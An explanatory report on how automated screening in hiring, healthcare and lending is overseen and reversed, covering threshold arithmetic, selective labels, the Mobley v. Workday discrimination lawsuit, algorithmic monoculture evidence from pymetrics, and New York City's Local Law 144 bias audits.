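# Automated decisions in hiring, healthcare and finance: how they are overseen and how hard they are to reverse

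## How automated screening works, and what can be reversed

Automated screening uses software to score or sort people, cases or orders, and the result decides, or nearly decides, which go forward. Employers screen job applicants this way, and hospitals screen patients for early signs of serious illness. Insurers use it to predict when a patient's care should end, lenders use it to refuse loans, and trading firms use it to place orders faster than any person could. A vendor usually makes the screen, and a deployer (the employer, hospital, insurer or firm) runs it on its own applicants, patients or customers. How well people can catch a screen's mistakes, and how much they can put right afterwards, depends first on how a score becomes a decision.

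### From a score to a decision

Most automated screening systems produce a number. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the usual process for résumés. Software extracts the résumé's text and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The software measures how closely that vector matches the job's requirements, or has a large language model recommend a score directly. It then ranks the applicants and sends a shortlist to a recruiter, who makes the final choice.

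A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above or below which the system acts. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this step. An applicant who scores well may go on to an interview, but the employer's system may reject an application that scores below the threshold before any recruiter has read it.

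Many deployers set no rejection threshold and use software only to rank applicants, leaving the choice to a person. This can have much the same effect as a threshold, because people stop reading before the end of the list. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, uses as its benchmark a routine in which recruiters examine 200 applications at a time and stop once they have filled 35 interview places. If the applications arrive in ranked order, nobody opens the ones below the stopping point, so a low rank works as a rejection that no one consciously made. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that rely on a system's recommendation in this way. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to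 treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

Employers often don't realise that their hiring decisions are solely automated, with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably making such decisions. Most had thought they were using decision support, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO did not inspect them, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is, though firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless.

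AI can also influence hiring before there are any candidates to rank. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was defining the job's qualifications, drafting the interview rubrics and summarising the conversations on which they based their decisions. Having an analyst run each search by hand does not help much either. Analysts at Barcelona's public employment agency do this on a commercial platform, but the vendor withheld its matching methods and ranking weights from both the agency and the auditors, whose findings appear in *Applied and Filtered* (2026). An analyst can therefore judge the profiles that the search returns but cannot tell why it left others out.

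### A worked example

In a group of 1,000 people, 50 might be true cases, such as patients who will develop sepsis or applicants who would do the job well. If a screen flags 30 of them and misses 20, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 60%. If it also flags 10% of the other 950 people, it adds 95 false alarms, for a total of 125 flags. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is then 30 out of 125, or 24%.

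With a 10% false alarm rate, about three flags in four are wrong, because the 950 people who are not true cases outnumber the 50 who are by 19 to 1. If the thousand included only 10 true cases, about 6% of the same screen's flags would be right, compared with 60% if it included 200. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the screen classifies 885 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a screen that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

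Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the table below, the middle row is the example just given, and the other two rows show plausible thresholds for the same screen.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | People flagged | True cases among them | Positive predictive value | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 40% | 4% | 58 | 20 | 34% | 30 |
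| Middle | 60% | 10% | 125 | 30 | 24% | 20 |
| Lower | 80% | 20% | 230 | 40 | 17% | 10 |

Moving from the middle setting to the lower one finds 10 more true cases and adds 95 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. In a hospital, a false alarm takes up staff time, and enough of them can wear down staff attention. In hiring, the employer invites the applicants who are flagged, so the people missed are good applicants it turned away. A lender's screen may instead flag likely defaulters, in which case each false alarm is a person refused a loan they would have repaid.

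Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare screens without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a screen scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.83. The measure does not account for how rare true cases are, so a deployer cannot tell from it alone how many flags will be right.

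*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested one vendor's model at four American health systems, using the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis because it was more than three times as common among the patients there. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient scoring 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

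### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

This arithmetic depends on knowing who the 50 true cases are, which an employer does not. It interviews the 125 people the screen selected, finds that 30 are good, and can calculate the positive predictive value. It cannot calculate the sensitivity, because the 20 good applicants it missed are among the 875 it rejected, and it never learns how they would have done.

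As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out, a lender cannot observe whether a loan it refused would have defaulted, and an employer cannot observe how someone it never hired would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Access to a firm's files does not solve it. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had demographic data on every applicant in its archive, but hiring and offer outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed.

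An employer could check for good applicants it missed by interviewing a random sample of the people it rejected. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would include about two good applicants. That takes many interviews, and the low number would look reassuring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, the UK and Germany. In it, 88% agreed that qualified candidates drop out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly, but the executives had no count of those candidates.

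Testing a screen only on the people it selected can make it look better or worse than it is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that evaluating lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Evaluators can partly correct for this when several people decide similar pools of cases by different rules. An applicant refused by one loan officer might have got a loan from another, so evaluators can use the differences between officers to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. A deployer that puts every applicant through the same screen loses this evidence.

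Hospitals are better placed to find the cases a model misses. A patient whom the sepsis model does not flag is still in the hospital, and if sepsis develops, it will usually appear in the patient's record. This allowed Wong and colleagues to measure the model's sensitivity. But they counted a case only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an infection that nobody suspected would not count. For much the same reason, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists diagnostic testing, along with hiring and credit, as an area where the problem arises.

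### Where a person can check

People can check a screen before a decision takes effect, while the system runs, or after the fact.

The first of these is human review, in which a person examines the output and can overrule it before anyone is harmed. The EDPS considers this stage the most consequential for that reason. It is also easy to do badly. Reviewers tend to follow the machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and some hesitate to overrule it for fear that it will turn out to have been right. If they read only the 125 flagged files, even careful reviewers will not find the 20 people missing from that group. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) connects the point to European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a deployer can appear to comply by having a person sign each one.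 The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, which a signature without real review does not provide.

A supervisor who monitors overall results instead of handling individual cases may do better. This second kind of check covers how many alerts the system raises, what share of each group it rejects, and whether its accuracy is drifting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it systemic oversight and gives the example of a designer who watches for drift and retrains the model. It can reveal patterns that no single file would show, but it comes too late for applicants who have already been rejected.

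That applicant has to rely on the third kind, an appeal or an audit. Under UK law, a person subject to a solely automated decision can contest it, explain their side and ask a human to review it. The right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that software made the decision, and the ICO found in focus groups that jobseekers often don't know how employers use such software. An audit can start without a complaint, but it needs records and the vendor's cooperation, which the auditors in Barcelona got only in part.

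According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers at every stage need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Institutions do not always provide either. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, found in October 2026 that some had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them. These firms had no clear route for challenging a decision when risks emerged, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

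### How screens enter an institution

Many organisations get automated screening tools as part of software they already own, rather than shopping for them separately. In hospitals, that software is the electronic health record. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI in 2025. Of those, 74% had models from the company that supplied their record system. Hospitals on the market-leading system, Epic, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals on other systems, after adjustment for size, ownership and finances.

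In hiring, automated screening runs through the applicant tracking system, the database in which an employer stores and sorts applications. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) surveyed 1,725 people, and 42% said that such systems were used frequently or handled all screening tasks. A tracking system can be used without scoring applicants, so this figure is an upper bound on this kind of automated screening. The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, found that the share of organisations using AI for any personnel task rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

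The best recent source for finance is a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI and that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems firms rated most important. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) stresses that the results describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. Adoption rates are also weak evidence of who makes the decisions. In the previous round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and full autonomy in only 2%. Firms classified their own systems, and the ICO's experience with employers is a reason to doubt how they distinguish partial from full automation.

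Employers usually justify automated screening by the volume of applications. In *Better Together*, AI conducted the screening interviews, which cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82 under the benchmark routine. Part of the work moved to the applicants, who spent about 4,170 hours in total on the interviews. The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues, however, reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and many had adopted the tools because managers told them to or because applicants were using AI too.

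Employers then adjust their staffing and procedures. An employer that plans for 82 hours of reading will not keep enough staff for 160. Surati and colleagues also heard signs of deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they rely on a system to do the task, especially among junior recruiters. This evidence is thin because it comes from 22 interviews, but deskilling would make the screen harder to remove later.

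### What can be undone

Suppose a lender's automated screening system wrongly refuses a mortgage. The applicant appeals, and a loan officer approves the application four months later. This reverses the decision, but by then somebody else has bought the house and the applicant has spent four more months paying rent. Making up for these losses requires a separate step, redress. The lender might also stop using the system, which is called withdrawal. It can then keep lending only if it has enough fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and procedures needed to do the work without the system.

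Granting appeals, withdrawing a screen and correcting past refusals are separate tasks. A lender can grant every appeal but keep using the screen, which will then make the same error with the next applicant. Withdrawing the screen can still leave thousands of past refusals in place. Correcting these on a large scale is difficult because the lender does not know which refusals were wrong, which is known as the selective labels problem. It would have to reopen all of them, which is possible only if it kept the files. By then, some of the applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate or given up.

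Fallback capacity is the easiest of the four to neglect, since nobody notices it is missing while the system works. If the employer in the recruiting example dropped its screen, it would need another 78 hours of reading each round from recruiters it may no longer employ. In Britain, the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options and to know how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In the October survey, firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

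## Workday: one vendor's applicant screening at thousands of employers

Workday is a Californian company whose software employers use for recruitment, payroll and personnel records. More than 11,500 organisations use it, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product, and employers made about 27 million job offers. Plaintiffs suing the company took the application and offer figures from a Workday witness, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI screening discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

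### Three features and who switches them on

The lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns three Workday features. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of them, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and gives the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Some applications show as pending or as impossible to score.

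Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch searches the employer's own records for current employees or past applicants who might suit a vacancy. Workday acquired both tools when it bought HiredScore in April 2024, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

Each employer decides whether to switch these features on, and Workday says most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Baltimore's city government recruits through Workday without AI résumé screening, and that parts of the University of Maryland system also leave it off. A rejection from an employer that uses Workday therefore doesn't show that any of the three features scored the application.

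Where an employer does use them, a low rating can end an application without the software explicitly rejecting it. Employers on Workday received about 13 applications for every offer in 2024 and, as with any ranked list, a recruiter may fill the job before reaching the "low" applications. People rated "low" then get a standard email when the vacancy closes, or hear nothing. Past applicants whom Fetch fails to suggest have even less sign of what happened, because they never learn that a recruiter was looking.

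### The case so far

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he had applied. A person probably didn't read that application, but the timing doesn't show which software rejected it. Employers can also set their own filters in Workday, such as a required licence, and these can reject an application just as quickly at any hour.

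American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether Mobley could sue the vendor. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

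Workday's software, as Mobley described it, itself assessed which applicants should go forward. Lin contrasted it with a spreadsheet, which an employer could use to sort applicants by age and refuse to interview anyone above a cutoff. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact proceed. Those claims allege that a rule that is neutral on its face puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

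The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, so its use under federal law now depends largely on lawsuits like this one.

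In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which people must choose to join. At this stage, the plaintiffs only had to allege plausibly that applicants over 40 had faced a common practice, and the ruling only allowed the court to notify others of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

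Under her definition, a person belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. A "low" rating could be enough, even if nobody knows what the recruiter did with it.

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite, so an appeals court could still reverse this ruling. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

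In March, Lin had also dismissed some claims under Californian law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. On 22 June she allowed most of the rewritten claims. She rejected Workday's argument that California's law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring took place in California. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* highlights another part of the ruling, that an agent can be directly liable under Californian law even where its customer, the employer, would not be. If that holds, vendors cannot leave it to employers to deal with discrimination.

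In the disability claim, a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer alleges that the software can pick up signs of illness from proxies, namely gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave. Lin let this claim proceed without deciding whether the software does so. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action, which could cover millions of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and, in a separate filing, asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and as of mid-November she had ruled on neither.

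### Who decides, and what the evidence can show

In the November filings, Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge its role job by job. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026).

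The plaintiffs argue that Workday applies common screening logic across its customers. They say the tools learn from past hiring and from employers' existing staff, and so repeat old biases. They also cite as evidence Workday's website, which advertised that the product could shorten hiring "by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "dispositioning" to mean settling what happens to an application.

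Both accounts can be partly true, since a recruiter can have the final say and still never open the lowest-ranked applications. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often recruiters opened low-rated applications and how often they advanced them. If they regularly did both, Workday's account would look much stronger.

The plaintiffs do have statistics on race and sex. According to a later episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their experts found that rejection rates were more than 18 standard deviations from what they would expect without a disparity for Black applicants, and more than 15 for women. Differences that extreme are unlikely to be due to chance, but the number of standard deviations doesn't measure the size of the gap. With a million applicants in each of two groups, selection rates of 50% and 49% would differ by about 14 standard deviations.

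The usual US measure of a gap's size is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. In the example, the ratio would be 0.98. The real gap in the plaintiffs' case may be far larger, but the standard deviations alone don't show its size.

The age claim, which 15,000 people have joined, has no comparable statistical analysis that directly tests whether older applicants did worse. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not examine age because the data obtained in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, contain no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

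It is also unclear how many of those people the software ever scored. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority, there is no evidence that it did. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to attributing every rejection to the software. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence that the features make no difference, because with 13 applications for each offer, most applications would end in rejection or silence at both groups of employers. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age at employers with and without the features.

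Some of the missing information may be recoverable. At the 2025 hearing, Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and could retrieve Candidate Skills Match scores if the customer consented. Its contracts bar it from applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. Lin suggested that graduation years could stand in for age. Workday says its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics, and that it tests them for bias. But a tool that ignores age can still favour traits that are more common among younger applicants, and checking for that requires information about applicants' ages.

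### When many employers use one screen

If many employers use the same faulty screen, it can wrongly reject an applicant at all of them instead of just one. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 0.1% of applicants (0.5¹⁰) are rejected by all ten. If they all use the same ranking and cutoff, they reject the same half, so 50% are rejected by all ten. The table shows the cases in between, where some employers share a ranking and the others decide independently.

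| Employers sharing one ranking, out of ten | Applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.2% |
| Five | 1.6% |
| Nine | 25% |
| Ten | 50% |

Applicants are rarely rejected by every employer unless nearly all employers share the ranking, because even one independent employer halves the rate. According to the plaintiffs' declarations, fewer than one employer in five had enabled a challenged feature. That figure leaves out other vendors, whose screens may resemble Workday's. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that outcomes become more alike when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying large general-purpose model, even if the finished products differ.

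The best evidence on real applicants comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens people through online games. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, while Workday says it only provides a connection to other companies' AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Employers typically reject applicants the model doesn't recommend.

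Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, got no recommendation. That figure has drawn attention, but the larger groups provide stronger evidence. For every number of applications, the researchers found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than predicted by their baseline, which assumed independent decisions.

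Part of the reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once is judged on those results by every employer they apply to through pymetrics in that time. In 42 cases, employers also shared a model, though few people applied to two employers with the same model.

It is harder to say how much of the excess the shared vendor caused, because ten employers working separately would also agree about many of the weaker applicants. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. The rate of total rejection closely matched the independence baseline. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make separate employers agree. The experiment is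 therefore a poor guide to what real applicants would face without a shared vendor. The pymetrics data also lack an independent measure of applicant quality.

The same study shows how much separate configuration can help. The researchers had pymetrics score a sample of applicants on 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people. Even the person with the fewest recommendations got 52. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation restricted applicants to models connected with the jobs they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

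Workday's customers also differ in the jobs they post, the features they enable and the weight they give to a rating. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant with each posting separately, so a nurse who rates "low" for an accounting job may rate "strong" for a nursing job. But if the software misread a foreign qualification, it could repeat the error at every employer that used the feature. Workday argues that its customers' settings vary too much for a class action. That variation would also limit how often the software leads many employers to reject the same applicant, but the public evidence so far doesn't show how much the settings change the rankings.

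Variation between employers can also hide discrimination when their results are pooled. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all pymetrics positions, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8. When they examined positions one at a time, 10.6% showed a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Official guidance on New York City's law requiring bias audits allows this kind of pooling. The finding supports Workday's view that each job needs its own analysis, but such an analysis could reveal more discrimination than the plaintiffs' totals do.

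An applicant who fails a shared screen may still find work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines which candidates ultimately get jobs. The top candidate on a shared ranking can accept only one offer, so the other employers have to move down the list. This helps applicants near the cutoff most, while those at the very bottom remain there for every employer that uses the ranking. Employers could also plan from the start for losing top candidates to each other. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models how firms that all see the same scores should choose whom to interview, since interviewing only the highest scorers means competing for the same few people.

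### What a court could put right

The plaintiffs want damages and an order stopping the alleged discrimination. Lin has suggested that a trial could first decide liability and any such order for the whole group, and then decide damages person by person. Applicants who intend to use Workday again can seek the order without proving that they were qualified for a particular job, but their qualifications could matter for damages.

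Stopping the features would be fairly easy, since employers can already turn them off and some run Workday without them. Employers would then need people to read the applications that the software used to sort. A court could instead let the features continue in altered form, but someone would have to test the new version with age data, which the case has so far lacked.

None of this would reopen past applications. The age collective reaches back to September 2020, so by the March hearing the oldest rejections will be more than six years old. Other people took those jobs, or the employers have since abolished them. Those employers are not defendants, and Workday had no power to offer the jobs. Even proof of discrimination would rarely show which applicant would otherwise have been hired, because only one of the people rejected for a vacancy could have filled it. Money can replace lost wages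 if someone shows that they would probably have been hired. It is a poorer remedy for being out of work for a long time, which can make later employers less willing to interview a person.

Workday has asked Lin to dismiss the age collective members' claims without prejudice if she breaks up the collective. Each member would still be able to sue alone, but few could afford to, and most don't know whether the software ever scored them.

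A rejected applicant could more realistically get a fair chance at a later vacancy. Employers that kept applicant records could search them for people who were passed over because of a faulty rating and invite those people to apply again. Fetch already searches past applicants this way, but it is one of the three features that the plaintiffs say discriminate.

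## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

The plaintiffs in the Workday case had to sue and obtain data before their experts could compare rejection rates by race and sex. New York City requires employers to publish similar comparisons before they use certain hiring software. The council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law was meant to help jobseekers avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to buy fairer ones. Few employers have published an audit, and it is hard to tell how many were required to.

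### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) contains the law, the rule that implements it and the city's official guidance. The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the rule, an employer meets this condition if it does any of the following:

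- relies solely on the output;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law doesn't cover a filter that an employer writes by hand, such as one that requires a licence. The law covers screening at any stage, not only the final choice, but the job must be linked to an office in the city. It protects only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so it generally wouldn't cover a tool that searches old applications for people to invite, as Workday's Fetch does.

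An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped make, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer alone is responsible for making sure it happened. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants, the results for each group and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

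Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and a general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. It must also explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes a right to "opt out".

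The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law gives applicants no compensation, though they keep any existing right to sue for discrimination.

### How the audit works

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women and selects 200 men and 105 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. The tool would have needed to select 120 women for the ratio to reach 0.80.

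American federal agencies call this 0.80 benchmark the four-fifths rule, and it is only a rule of thumb. Unlawful discrimination can be absent at a ratio of 0.70 or present at 0.85. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. In the city's own example, no ratio for sex or race alone is below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. That group has only 17 women, so selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids erratic figures, but Wright and colleagues found that most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

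Many tools score applicants and let the employer set the threshold. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and 200 of the men and 150 of the women score above the median. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 70 highest scorers, and 50 are men and 20 are women, the interview rates are 12.5% and 6.7%, a ratio of 0.53. The published audit would show no disparity, even though men were nearly twice as likely to get an interview.

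The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the characteristics at issue in the Workday case. It also does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratio in a large sample would be close to 1. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains that under federal law, an employer whose tool has a disparate impact must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The city's audit provides evidence of any disparity, but an employer would need other evidence to meet that standard.

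### What the published audits contain

About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as jobseekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such tool, believe that its tool is exempt, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have emailed the notice to applicants or put the documents where the students didn't find them. It might also have kept its audit results private or never have heard of the law. An outsider cannot tell these situations apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply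 to them. Another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, so at least one employer could hire in the city without them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, but employers with good results may have been more willing to publish. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These interviews cannot establish how common this is, but employers have a clear motive to withhold bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

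A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more low ratios. It was presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and covered 116 audits published by early November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

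Even the favourable results are uncertain because the required calculations leave out applicants who did not give their race or sex. Such applicants appeared in 83% of the audits. Suppose that 100 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 105 out of 400, or 26%, and their impact ratio to 0.53. If the tool had selected all 100 women, the ratio would be 1.03.

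Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The data auditors have may not describe the employer's own hiring. The rule lets them pool records from several employers and different kinds of job, which can hide disparities, as the pymetrics data showed. Several companies using tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to have posted results from the same analyses. Auditors can use test data if there are too few real records, as 16% of the reports did. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which doesn't show how the tool treats real people.

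Employers also have to renew the audit every year if they keep using a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have dropped their tools, but the public record doesn't show which ones did.

### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

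*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the percentage comes from only 12 calls, so it is a rough estimate. The post also reports that the city received two complaints in two years. Because the hotline was so unreliable and applicants often don't know that software screened them, the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

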